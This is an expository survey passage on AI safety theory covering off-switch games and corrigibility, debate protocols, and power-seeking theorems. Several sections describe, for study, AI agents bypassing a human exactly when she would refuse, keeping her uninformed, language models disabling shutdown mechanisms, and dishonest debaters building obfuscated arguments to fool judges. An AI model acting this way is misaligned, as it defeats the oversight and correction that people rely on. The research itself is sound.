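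Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a related difficulty the *problem of fully updated deference*. The robot waits only because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. Suppose it has studied her so thoroughly that it can predict her decision and would learn nothing by waiting, yet it still gives the action a 60% chance of being good. Acting is worth 2.8, while waiting is worth 2.8 if she will approve and 0 if she will refuse. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass her exactly when she would stop it, although it is still uncertain about what she wants.

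The theorem also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the human's payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. If a question reduces the payoff by $c$, asking is worth $6 - c$ in the example, so the robot asks as long as $c$ is below 3.2. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, a reduction of 0.1 would stop it from asking.

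### A human who knows less than the robot

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues let each of them see only part of the situation. As an extreme case, suppose only the robot knows whether $U$ is +10 or −8. If it always waits for the human's decision, she can do no better than approve everything, for an average of 2.8. If it decides for itself, the average is 6. Garber and colleagues proved that when one player's observations add nothing to the other's, the better-informed player can make the decision alone without loss.

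The less obvious cases are those in which each player knows something that the other doesn't. In one of their examples, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
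|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 7/4, the highest they can achieve. The assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time, even though they share the same payoff.

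One might expect the assistant to ask more often if the human knew more, but she may get fewer requests. A second example has three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait and for her to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to wait only with code B, which raises the average to 4/3. On version 1.1, she wants to approve code B but not code A, and she can't see which one the assistant has. She can infer from a request that the code is B only if the assistant never asks about A.

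Direct communication can solve this problem. In the first example, if the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had, it could always wait and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is optimal whenever the assistant can report everything it has seen. But they also constructed games in which the assistant can send only a limited number of different messages, and allowing one more changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

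The human in these examples works out what a request implies. Garber and colleagues also studied a human who doesn't, and found that the assistant may still wait less when she knows more. Giving her better information can even lower the payoff, so the assistant could have a reason to keep her uninformed.

By assumption, the assistant has a correct model and shares the human's goal, so whenever it acts without asking her, it does so for her benefit. But an assistant with Carey's sign error would also have a reason to act without asking, and a human who lacks the assistant's information would find it hard to tell which kind she has.

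### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, examines what the theorem requires of the robot's own reasoning. He first argues that the robot may misread the human, who may mumble, lie or deceive herself about what she wants. In his example, a robot thinks that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected value of asking falls to $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so the robot stops asking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

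Good's theorem still holds for this robot, because deferring involves more than learning the human's answer. A robot that defers also gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal. Suppose that in the running example the human's answer is wrong 40% of the time. Deferring is worth $6 - 9.2 \times 0.4 = 2.32$, less than the 2.8 from acting. If the robot could hear her answer and then decide for itself, a refusal would lower the probability that the action is good from 0.6 to 0.5. The robot would still expect a payoff of +1 from the action, so it would be willing to hear her answer but would act either way.

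One can object that a robot with good reason to think it has misheard *should* go ahead. Neth agrees that this looks acceptable if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers can't write down the correct reward function, and he sees no reason to think the correct prior will be easier to write down. One can also object that such failures might be rare. Neth replies that a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic, and that people send misleading signals about their preferences all the time.

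His other point is that some robots would turn down free information. Good's theorem assumes an expected utility maximizer, but a designer might prefer a robot that pays special attention to the worst case. One such rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the *square* of the probability of getting it. In the running example, this rule values acting at $-8 + 0.6^2 \times 18 = -1.52$. If the human is wrong one time in three, asking leads to −8 with probability 0.133, to 0 with probability 0.467 and to +10 with probability 0.4, so its value is

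$$-8 + 0.867^2 \times 8 + 0.4^2 \times 10 \approx -0.39.$$

This robot switches itself off without asking, which is safe but useless. An expected utility maximizer would have asked. Neth notes that agents with imprecise probabilities can also avoid information.

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction, so a sophisticated robot should allow for some chance that it will fail to update this way. According to Neth, if there is any such chance, however small, there is some decision in which the robot does better to refuse free information. He concludes that designers must choose between proving strong guarantees for robots they may never be able to build and proving weak ones for a wider range of robots.

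### Making deference a goal in itself

In all these versions the robot waits only if waiting serves its goal. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead rewards waiting directly. His aim is *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities,

$$U_A = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i U_i.$$

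1. $U_1$ is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
2. $U_2$ penalizes any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. $U_3$ is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. $U_4$ penalizes actions that change what the agent could later achieve on a range of other goals, as irreversible actions do.
5. $U_5$ is the ordinary payoff from the task, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

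The weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, and Nayebi requires gaps between them:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $c$ is the size of the smallest penalty that $U_4$ gives to an action with side effects. He proved that in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, every optimal agent then waits whenever it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible side effects. It pursues the task only within these limits.

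With $B = 10$, $c = 0.5$ and weights of 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, waiting instead of acting adds 200 to the first term. By not waiting, an agent could gain at most 120 from truthfulness, 50 from low impact and 20 from the task, or 190 in total. It therefore waits even if it is certain that $U$ is +10 and the human often makes mistakes, whether or not she has private information.

Unlike the original theorem, this guarantee covers the agent's obedience rather than its benefit to the human. In the running example, an agent that always waits gets $6 - 9.2e$. The human would be better off if it acted alone once $e$ exceeds 0.35, and better off without it once $e$ exceeds 0.65. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. To show that his agent does no harm on average, he has to assume that the human switches it off whenever the action looks worse to her than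 shutdown, and that shutdown is harmless on average.

The agent must also have the right five utilities. If it learns them from data, the probability that it fails to wait, lies or causes side effects is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ measures how far its planning falls short of the optimum, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in its total utility in any situation, and $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, $C$ is 0.32. Even with perfect planning, a guarantee that the agent fails less than 5% of the time requires its total utility to be accurate to within 0.04 in every situation, on a scale where waiting alone is worth 200. A sign error in $U_1$ would far exceed this. Nayebi accepts that the remaining problem is the familiar one of learning accurate utilities from limited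 data.

He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. But if an adversary can modify the agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever violate the conditions. A randomized algorithm can efficiently check whether it will do so within a fixed number of steps.

### More than one utility

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) keep the original idea that a robot should defer because it is uncertain, but change what it is uncertain about. In their version, the robot first learns the human's utility from her comparisons between pairs of options. They proved that deferring is always optimal if she is rational and the robot is uncertain, and never optimal if she makes mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty.

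They tested this by simulating 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility, as a standard neural network would, never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximate Bayesian methods sometimes deferred, and the choice of method made little difference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about uncertainty. Its example assumes that the robot and human share a known prior, which the paper concedes is unlikely in practice.

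The comparisons can also mislead the robot. Suppose an action scores +10 on one thing the human cares about, such as cost, and −8 on another, such as comfort. If she gives cost a weight of $w$ and comfort a weight of $1-w$, the action is worth $18w - 8$ to her, which is positive only when $w$ is above 0.44. A person with no settled weight may approve the action one day and refuse it the next. If she has to choose each time, she will seem to make random mistakes, and a robot with no uncertainty about her utility will then never defer to her.

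Benavoli and colleagues therefore drop completeness, the assumption that the human, given any two options, either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. She may say that she can't compare them, and the robot learns several utilities instead of one. If she is rational, deferring is never *dominated*, meaning that no other option is better by the standard they use for comparing several utilities. This is weaker than the original result, because acting without her may be undominated too. In such cases, they say, the robot remains undecided and takes no action.

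For shutdown commands, Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* utility, which compares two options first by whether they obey the command and considers the task only if they tie. A fixed bonus for obeying isn't enough, because a robot that can gain 10 on each task by ignoring the command will give up a bonus of 25 once it has three tasks to finish. An infinite bonus would make the robot unable to tell good work from bad, since every option that earned the bonus would have the same infinite value. Nayebi's finite weights can also put obedience first in a single round, because the task payoff has a known limit.

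A well-known drawback of strict rankings is that a robot that puts "do not kill" first can never drive a car, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think the shutdown command avoids most of this difficulty because it is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. They leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system. Writing the command into a language model's instructions doesn't create one. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority over the user's requests.

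Benavoli and colleagues also answer Neth's objections. They model misleading answers as noise, and argue that approximate Bayesian updating is much better than ignoring uncertainty. Neither reply restores the guarantee, because under their theorem the best choice with a noisy human depends on the case. They agree with Neth that a robot might fail to update its beliefs, or decide not to, and regard this as an open problem. They also concede that Garber and colleagues' setting undermines their guarantees, because a robot and a human with the same tastes can still disagree about what to do if they hold different beliefs about the world.

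## Debate between AI systems with limited computing power

In the partially observable off-switch game, a human who knows less than her AI assistant may do best to let it act without asking her. Debate is a way to give such a person more control. A second AI system, as capable as the first, earns its reward by exposing mistakes in the first one's answers, and the human only has to judge their argument.

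*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the one who said the most true and useful things. Asked where to go on vacation, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice replies that the human's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and doesn't have to weigh everything that could be said about both places. Whether the game rewards honesty depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

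### What unlimited debaters can settle

Their theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Working alone, $H$ can answer only the questions it can solve itself. If Alice gives it a solution to check, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may then raise an objection, Alice wins when she has a solution that survives every objection. With $n$ statements in all, she can force a win exactly when

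$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1.$$

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a textbook result, every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form above, with a suitable $H$ and polynomially many statements. Optimal debate therefore lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE.

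Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 primes below $2^{20}$, which is one too many. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two counts must add up to 82,026, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it in the same way. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A debate about the primes below $2^{1000}$ would take only 1,000 splits, although the range contains about $10^{301}$ numbers.

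But Bob has to know the right count to point to the wrong half, and no realistic computer could find it for a range that large. The theorem assumes an honest debater with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE. In their much smaller experiment, a judge that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

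### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They found several weaknesses in the rules and fixed most of them. One fix was *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a separate copy of the opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so that a liar has trouble keeping the story consistent. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to locate, and they had no fix for this.

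Suppose Alice claims that $N$, a 600-digit product of two secret primes, is prime. Bob knows she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice argues that if $N$ weren't prime, it would have a factor between 2 and $\sqrt{N}$. She cuts this range into 1,000 intervals and claims that each of them contains no factor. Her conclusion follows from these 1,000 claims, and 999 of them are true. To name the false one, Bob would have to partly factor $N$ by finding which interval contains the smaller prime, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

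An unlimited Bob would point to the right interval each time until the factor appeared. The limited Bob has to guess, and has a 99.9% chance of picking a true step. Even if he guesses right, Alice can cut that interval into 1,000 again. After about 100 rounds they reach a single number, the judge finds that it doesn't divide $N$, and Alice wins.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever he claims there is a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about a correct argument. Random spot checks don't help much either, since checking 100 of the 1,000 steps gives her a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and she would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. DupocBot's search was also limited, but there was a short proof for it to find.

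Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, since Bob may be able to explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They saw no similar way to expose the dishonest debater in the physics debates. By their account, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, repeating the process until she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only what the debaters could have verified themselves. This is the class MA, the problems whose solutions a fast randomized algorithm can check, and it is probably far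 smaller than PSPACE.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require that the honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They model human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no. The judge consults the oracle by asking real people, while the debaters predict its answers from what they learned in training.

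In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning has $T$ steps, the honest debater's work is of order $T \log T$, and the number of questions for humans doesn't grow with $T$. For example, if Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each small enough for a person to judge, Bob goes through them all to find the flaw, and a person checks only the step he names. Alice can't use the interval trick in this protocol, because nobody can judge directly whether a huge interval contains a factor. She would have to write out a division for each of about $10^{300}$ candidates.

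The protocol therefore covers problems whose solutions have a justification of polynomial length that people could check in full if they had the time. Alice may find the solution herself, as long as she can write out the justification.

Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers vary randomly. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and says that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with Alice's figure. This version works well only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to the answers. Suppose that changing the probability of every answer by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final result by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgements is then proportional to $K^2$, and the honest side wins with probability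 at least 3/5, which can be increased by repetition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean.

For a chain of 1,000 judgements that must all be correct, $K$ is about 1,000, and checking every step would take less work than running the protocol. The constants are also large. Even when $K$ is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed judgement.

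### How little the judge must read

The trick of checking one disputed step also limits how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, treat a computation as a circuit of $m$ logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of

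$$\log_2 m + 3 \text{ bits}.$$

Applying this to the judge's own computation in the 2018 theorem proves that she can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, she must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Letting her choose at random which bits to read hardly lowers this number.

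For a million-bit input, this minimum is about 20 bits. The paper presents 20 bits as roughly enough for any problem that debate can decide, but the upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, it is 43 bits, which is still small.

However, this theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge needs to read only 43 bits but still depends on Bob to find the right address, and Bob can't find it when the argument is obfuscated. The paper leaves debaters with limited computing power and human judgement as open problems.

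### Estimating instead of pointing

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument, whereas debate was originally attractive because the debaters could examine one small part of an argument too long to write down. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to splitting claims into subclaims. In this protocol, first published in 2025, Bob now only has to say how likely the subclaims are, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

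1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
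4. A random draw from this distribution decides which subclaims count as true for the moment, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim would then be true. If Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference on average and Bob loses it. If it was wrong in the other direction, she pays him.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with higher stakes.
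6. After $d$ levels, a human judges the last subclaim, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

For example, suppose Bob calls a claim 90% likely and Alice says "too high". If Bob's distribution over the subclaims implies 60%, Alice gains 0.3 times the stake on average.

Suppose Alice offers 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each step then has a 99.9% probability of being true, while the claim as a whole has a probability of 0. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She can pick a step and bet that 99.9% is too low, but she then wins 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, for an average of zero.

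The main theorem has two halves. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument meets a condition described below, earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any Bob, however powerful. Here $\rho$ is a number set in advance that measures how fragile her argument may be. *Soundness* means that for any strategy of Alice's, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computing power can hold her average payoff to

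$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who is wrong on a fifth of the questions therefore loses about a fifth of what honesty would have earned her.

### Stability

Completeness needs the extra condition because Bob may be the dishonest debater. Suppose all 1,000 of Alice's steps are correct, but Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Each probability is off by only 0.001, so Alice gains very little by disputing any of them, and Bob gets away with rating a true claim at 0. The protocol can't distinguish this debate from the one in which a step was false.

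Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *$\rho$-stable*, meaning that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the implied probability for the claim is off by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For a chain of 1,000 steps, $\rho$ is 1,000. But suppose a claim depends on what the majority of nine studies found, and all nine support it. If each has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is at most 0.9. The chance that five or more are wrong is then at most $0.9/5$, or 18%, even if their errors are correlated, so $\rho$ is 1.8. Five levels of such arguments contain $9^5 = 59{,}049$ basic claims, but a useful training signal requires only on the order of $1.8^5$, or about 19, debates.

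This condition was hard to state correctly. The paper's 2025 version defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of the separate probability of each subclaim, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.

Stability protects honest arguments from being rejected, but soundness doesn't depend on it. If Alice knows only a fragile argument for a true claim, she loses, which the paper describes as erring on the side of safety. Barnes and Christiano had worried that judges couldn't tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. Prover-estimator debate doesn't tell them apart either, and keeps the obfuscated arguments from winning by rejecting both kinds.

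The soundness guarantee is also limited. The bound on the size of Bob's circuit contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 134 million for nine subclaims and impractically large for 1,000. To construct Bob, the proof starts with uniform probabilities and corrects them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. His strategy also depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The paper shows that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which she commits to a strategy knowing that Bob will choose his best response to it.

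### A protocol that nobody can beat by much

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced Bob's probabilities with a lottery. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob then gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \geq 0$. He chooses the weights to make their total as small as possible, subject to the condition that

$$\sum_{i \in B} t_i \geq 1$$

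for every set $B$ of answers whose reversal would overturn Alice's conclusion. The smallest possible total is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument, and it is exactly the smallest $\rho$ for which the argument is stable. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate continues with that one.

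Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 (about 1 in 4) chance of finding a false subclaim. If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only 1 in 50. But he can then win without finding a mistake, by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

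Over $d$ levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. When $\rho$ is 4 and there are three levels, this bound is 1 in 64, so Bob is more than 99% likely to catch the claim at least once in 300 repetitions. Checking everything would mean judging $99^3 = 970{,}299$ basic claims. The guarantee holds for every question. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, so neither can do better by cheating, whatever the other does.

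Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and no two basic claims are the same. To reach the right verdict with an error rate of at most $e$, Bob and the judge together then need at least

$$(1-2e)\,\rho^d$$

human judgements, including those that Bob predicts for himself. For a single chain of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 5%, this is 900. In doubly-efficient debate Bob reads all 1,000 steps, so he is already close to the best anyone can do.

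The bound assumes that human judgement is a black box. If the debaters had the code that produces it, they could use much stronger methods from the theory of interactive proofs, but nobody knows how to write that code. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) replace the two debaters with a single prover, who can convince the judge if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers have a certain algebraic structure. Li and colleagues point out that the first condition is a special case of low sensitivity, so stability is still needed without the second debater.

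### From theorems to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. Their argument makes four main claims:

- Training has made the system good at debate.
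- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The system stays honest while it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Debate theorems support the second claim only if the honest debater knows a stable argument and the judge is reliable. Irving and colleagues worried that if one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. The 2023 protocol allows for random disagreement among raters, but it doesn't help when most people share the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some set of questions. They also assumed that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately.

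The first claim depends on training reaching an equilibrium, and none of these theorems proves that it will. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that he stays close to his best reply. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy.

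The last two claims are about what happens after training, so developers would have to support them with other evidence. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques and use it mainly to find research problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for coming too late. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to decide how to reduce its hazards, whereas alignment researchers have tended to present one after development to justify deployment. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most because its argument depends on how the developers train the system.

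## Power-seeking theorems without optimal agents

The safety case for debate is about an AI system that could sabotage the company it works for. One reason to think it might do so is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more freedom and resources. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would therefore pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*. For example, an agent that makes paperclips and an agent that calculates digits of $\pi$ both need electricity, and neither can continue once somebody switches it off. Critics suspected that Omohundro and Bostrom were merely projecting human instincts onto machines.

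*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the power-seeking claim into theorems about Markov decision processes (MDPs). The theorems assume that agents always act optimally, which real agents rarely do in complicated environments. Later work removed that assumption but kept the theorems' method of counting goals, and most of the criticism is now about that method.

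### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues' running example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut itself down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't leave a room once it enters. Each room has two states past its entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one.

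A goal in this setting is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward an optimal agent collects from state $s$ onwards, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

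Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in whichever state has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the POWER there is 2/3. In the left-hand room, the state where the agent can stay has a POWER of about 0.58 if $\gamma$ is close to 1.

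These values depend on how likely each reward function is. If only the shutdown state carried a reward, that state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted conclusions that don't depend on the choice of probabilities, so they looked at *orbits*. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions you can get by rearranging its rewards among the states. They say that a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many members as the opposite claim does.

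Everything the agent can do in the left-hand room has a counterpart in the right-hand room, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose some reward function makes going left strictly better. Swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts gives another reward function in the same orbit, under which going right is strictly better. So in every orbit, going right is strictly better at least as often as going left. The theorem extends this argument to any two actions for which everything possible after one has a counterpart after the other, provided that no other action leads to the same states.

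A related theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. If such an agent could stay forever in any of several states, then for most reward functions it doesn't end up staying in any given one. Shutdown is one of these states, because an agent that shuts down can't leave it, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

### Retargetability in place of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the power-seeking argument requires *retargetability* rather than optimal agents. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its parameters, such as its reward function, changes the outcomes it brings about.

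Their first example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. The three endings have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives an orbit of six:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
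| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

An agent that picks the best ending survives in four of the six cases. In any row where the ghost is best, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each row in which Pac-Man dies therefore produces two in which he survives, with no repeats.

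The general theorem replaces the endings with any two sets of outcomes, $A$ and $B$, and the values with any parameter $\theta$ whose entries can be permuted. Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the agent brings about something in $A$. The agent is *simply retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single permutation $\phi$ such that

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \quad\text{implies}\quad f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

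Since $\phi$ is injective, every orbit then has at least as many members that favor $B$ as favor $A$.

The agent is *multiply retargetable*, with multiplicity $n$, if in each orbit there are $n$ permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each of them turns every parameter that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$.
2. The new parameter is still among those under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new parameter.

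If $N_A$ members of an orbit favor $A$, the $n$ permutations turn them into $nN_A$ different members that favor $B$. So

$$N_B \geq n\,N_A,$$

and, leaving ties aside, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the orbit favors $B$. For Pac-Man $n$ is 2, which gives the two thirds in the table.

This proof doesn't require the agent to choose well. An agent that always picks the worst ending dies in the two rows where the ghost is worth 0 and survives in the other four. An agent that makes mistakes might choose each ending with a probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the ending's value and a larger $T$ means more mistakes. When $T$ is 5, this agent dies with probability 0.67 in the two rows where the ghost is best and at most 0.24 in the others, so survival is again more likely in four rows. When $T$ is 20, survival is more likely in all six. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always chooses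 the ghost, whatever the values, because that agent isn't retargetable.

The new theorem also gives a stronger guarantee. In the eight-state example, the agent can settle in the shutdown state or in three others. The earlier theorem guarantees only that an agent maximizing average reward avoids shutdown in at least half of each orbit, again leaving ties aside. The new theorem raises this to three quarters by using three permutations, each of which swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of one of the other three.

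### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli applied the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for AI systems because rewards are rare.

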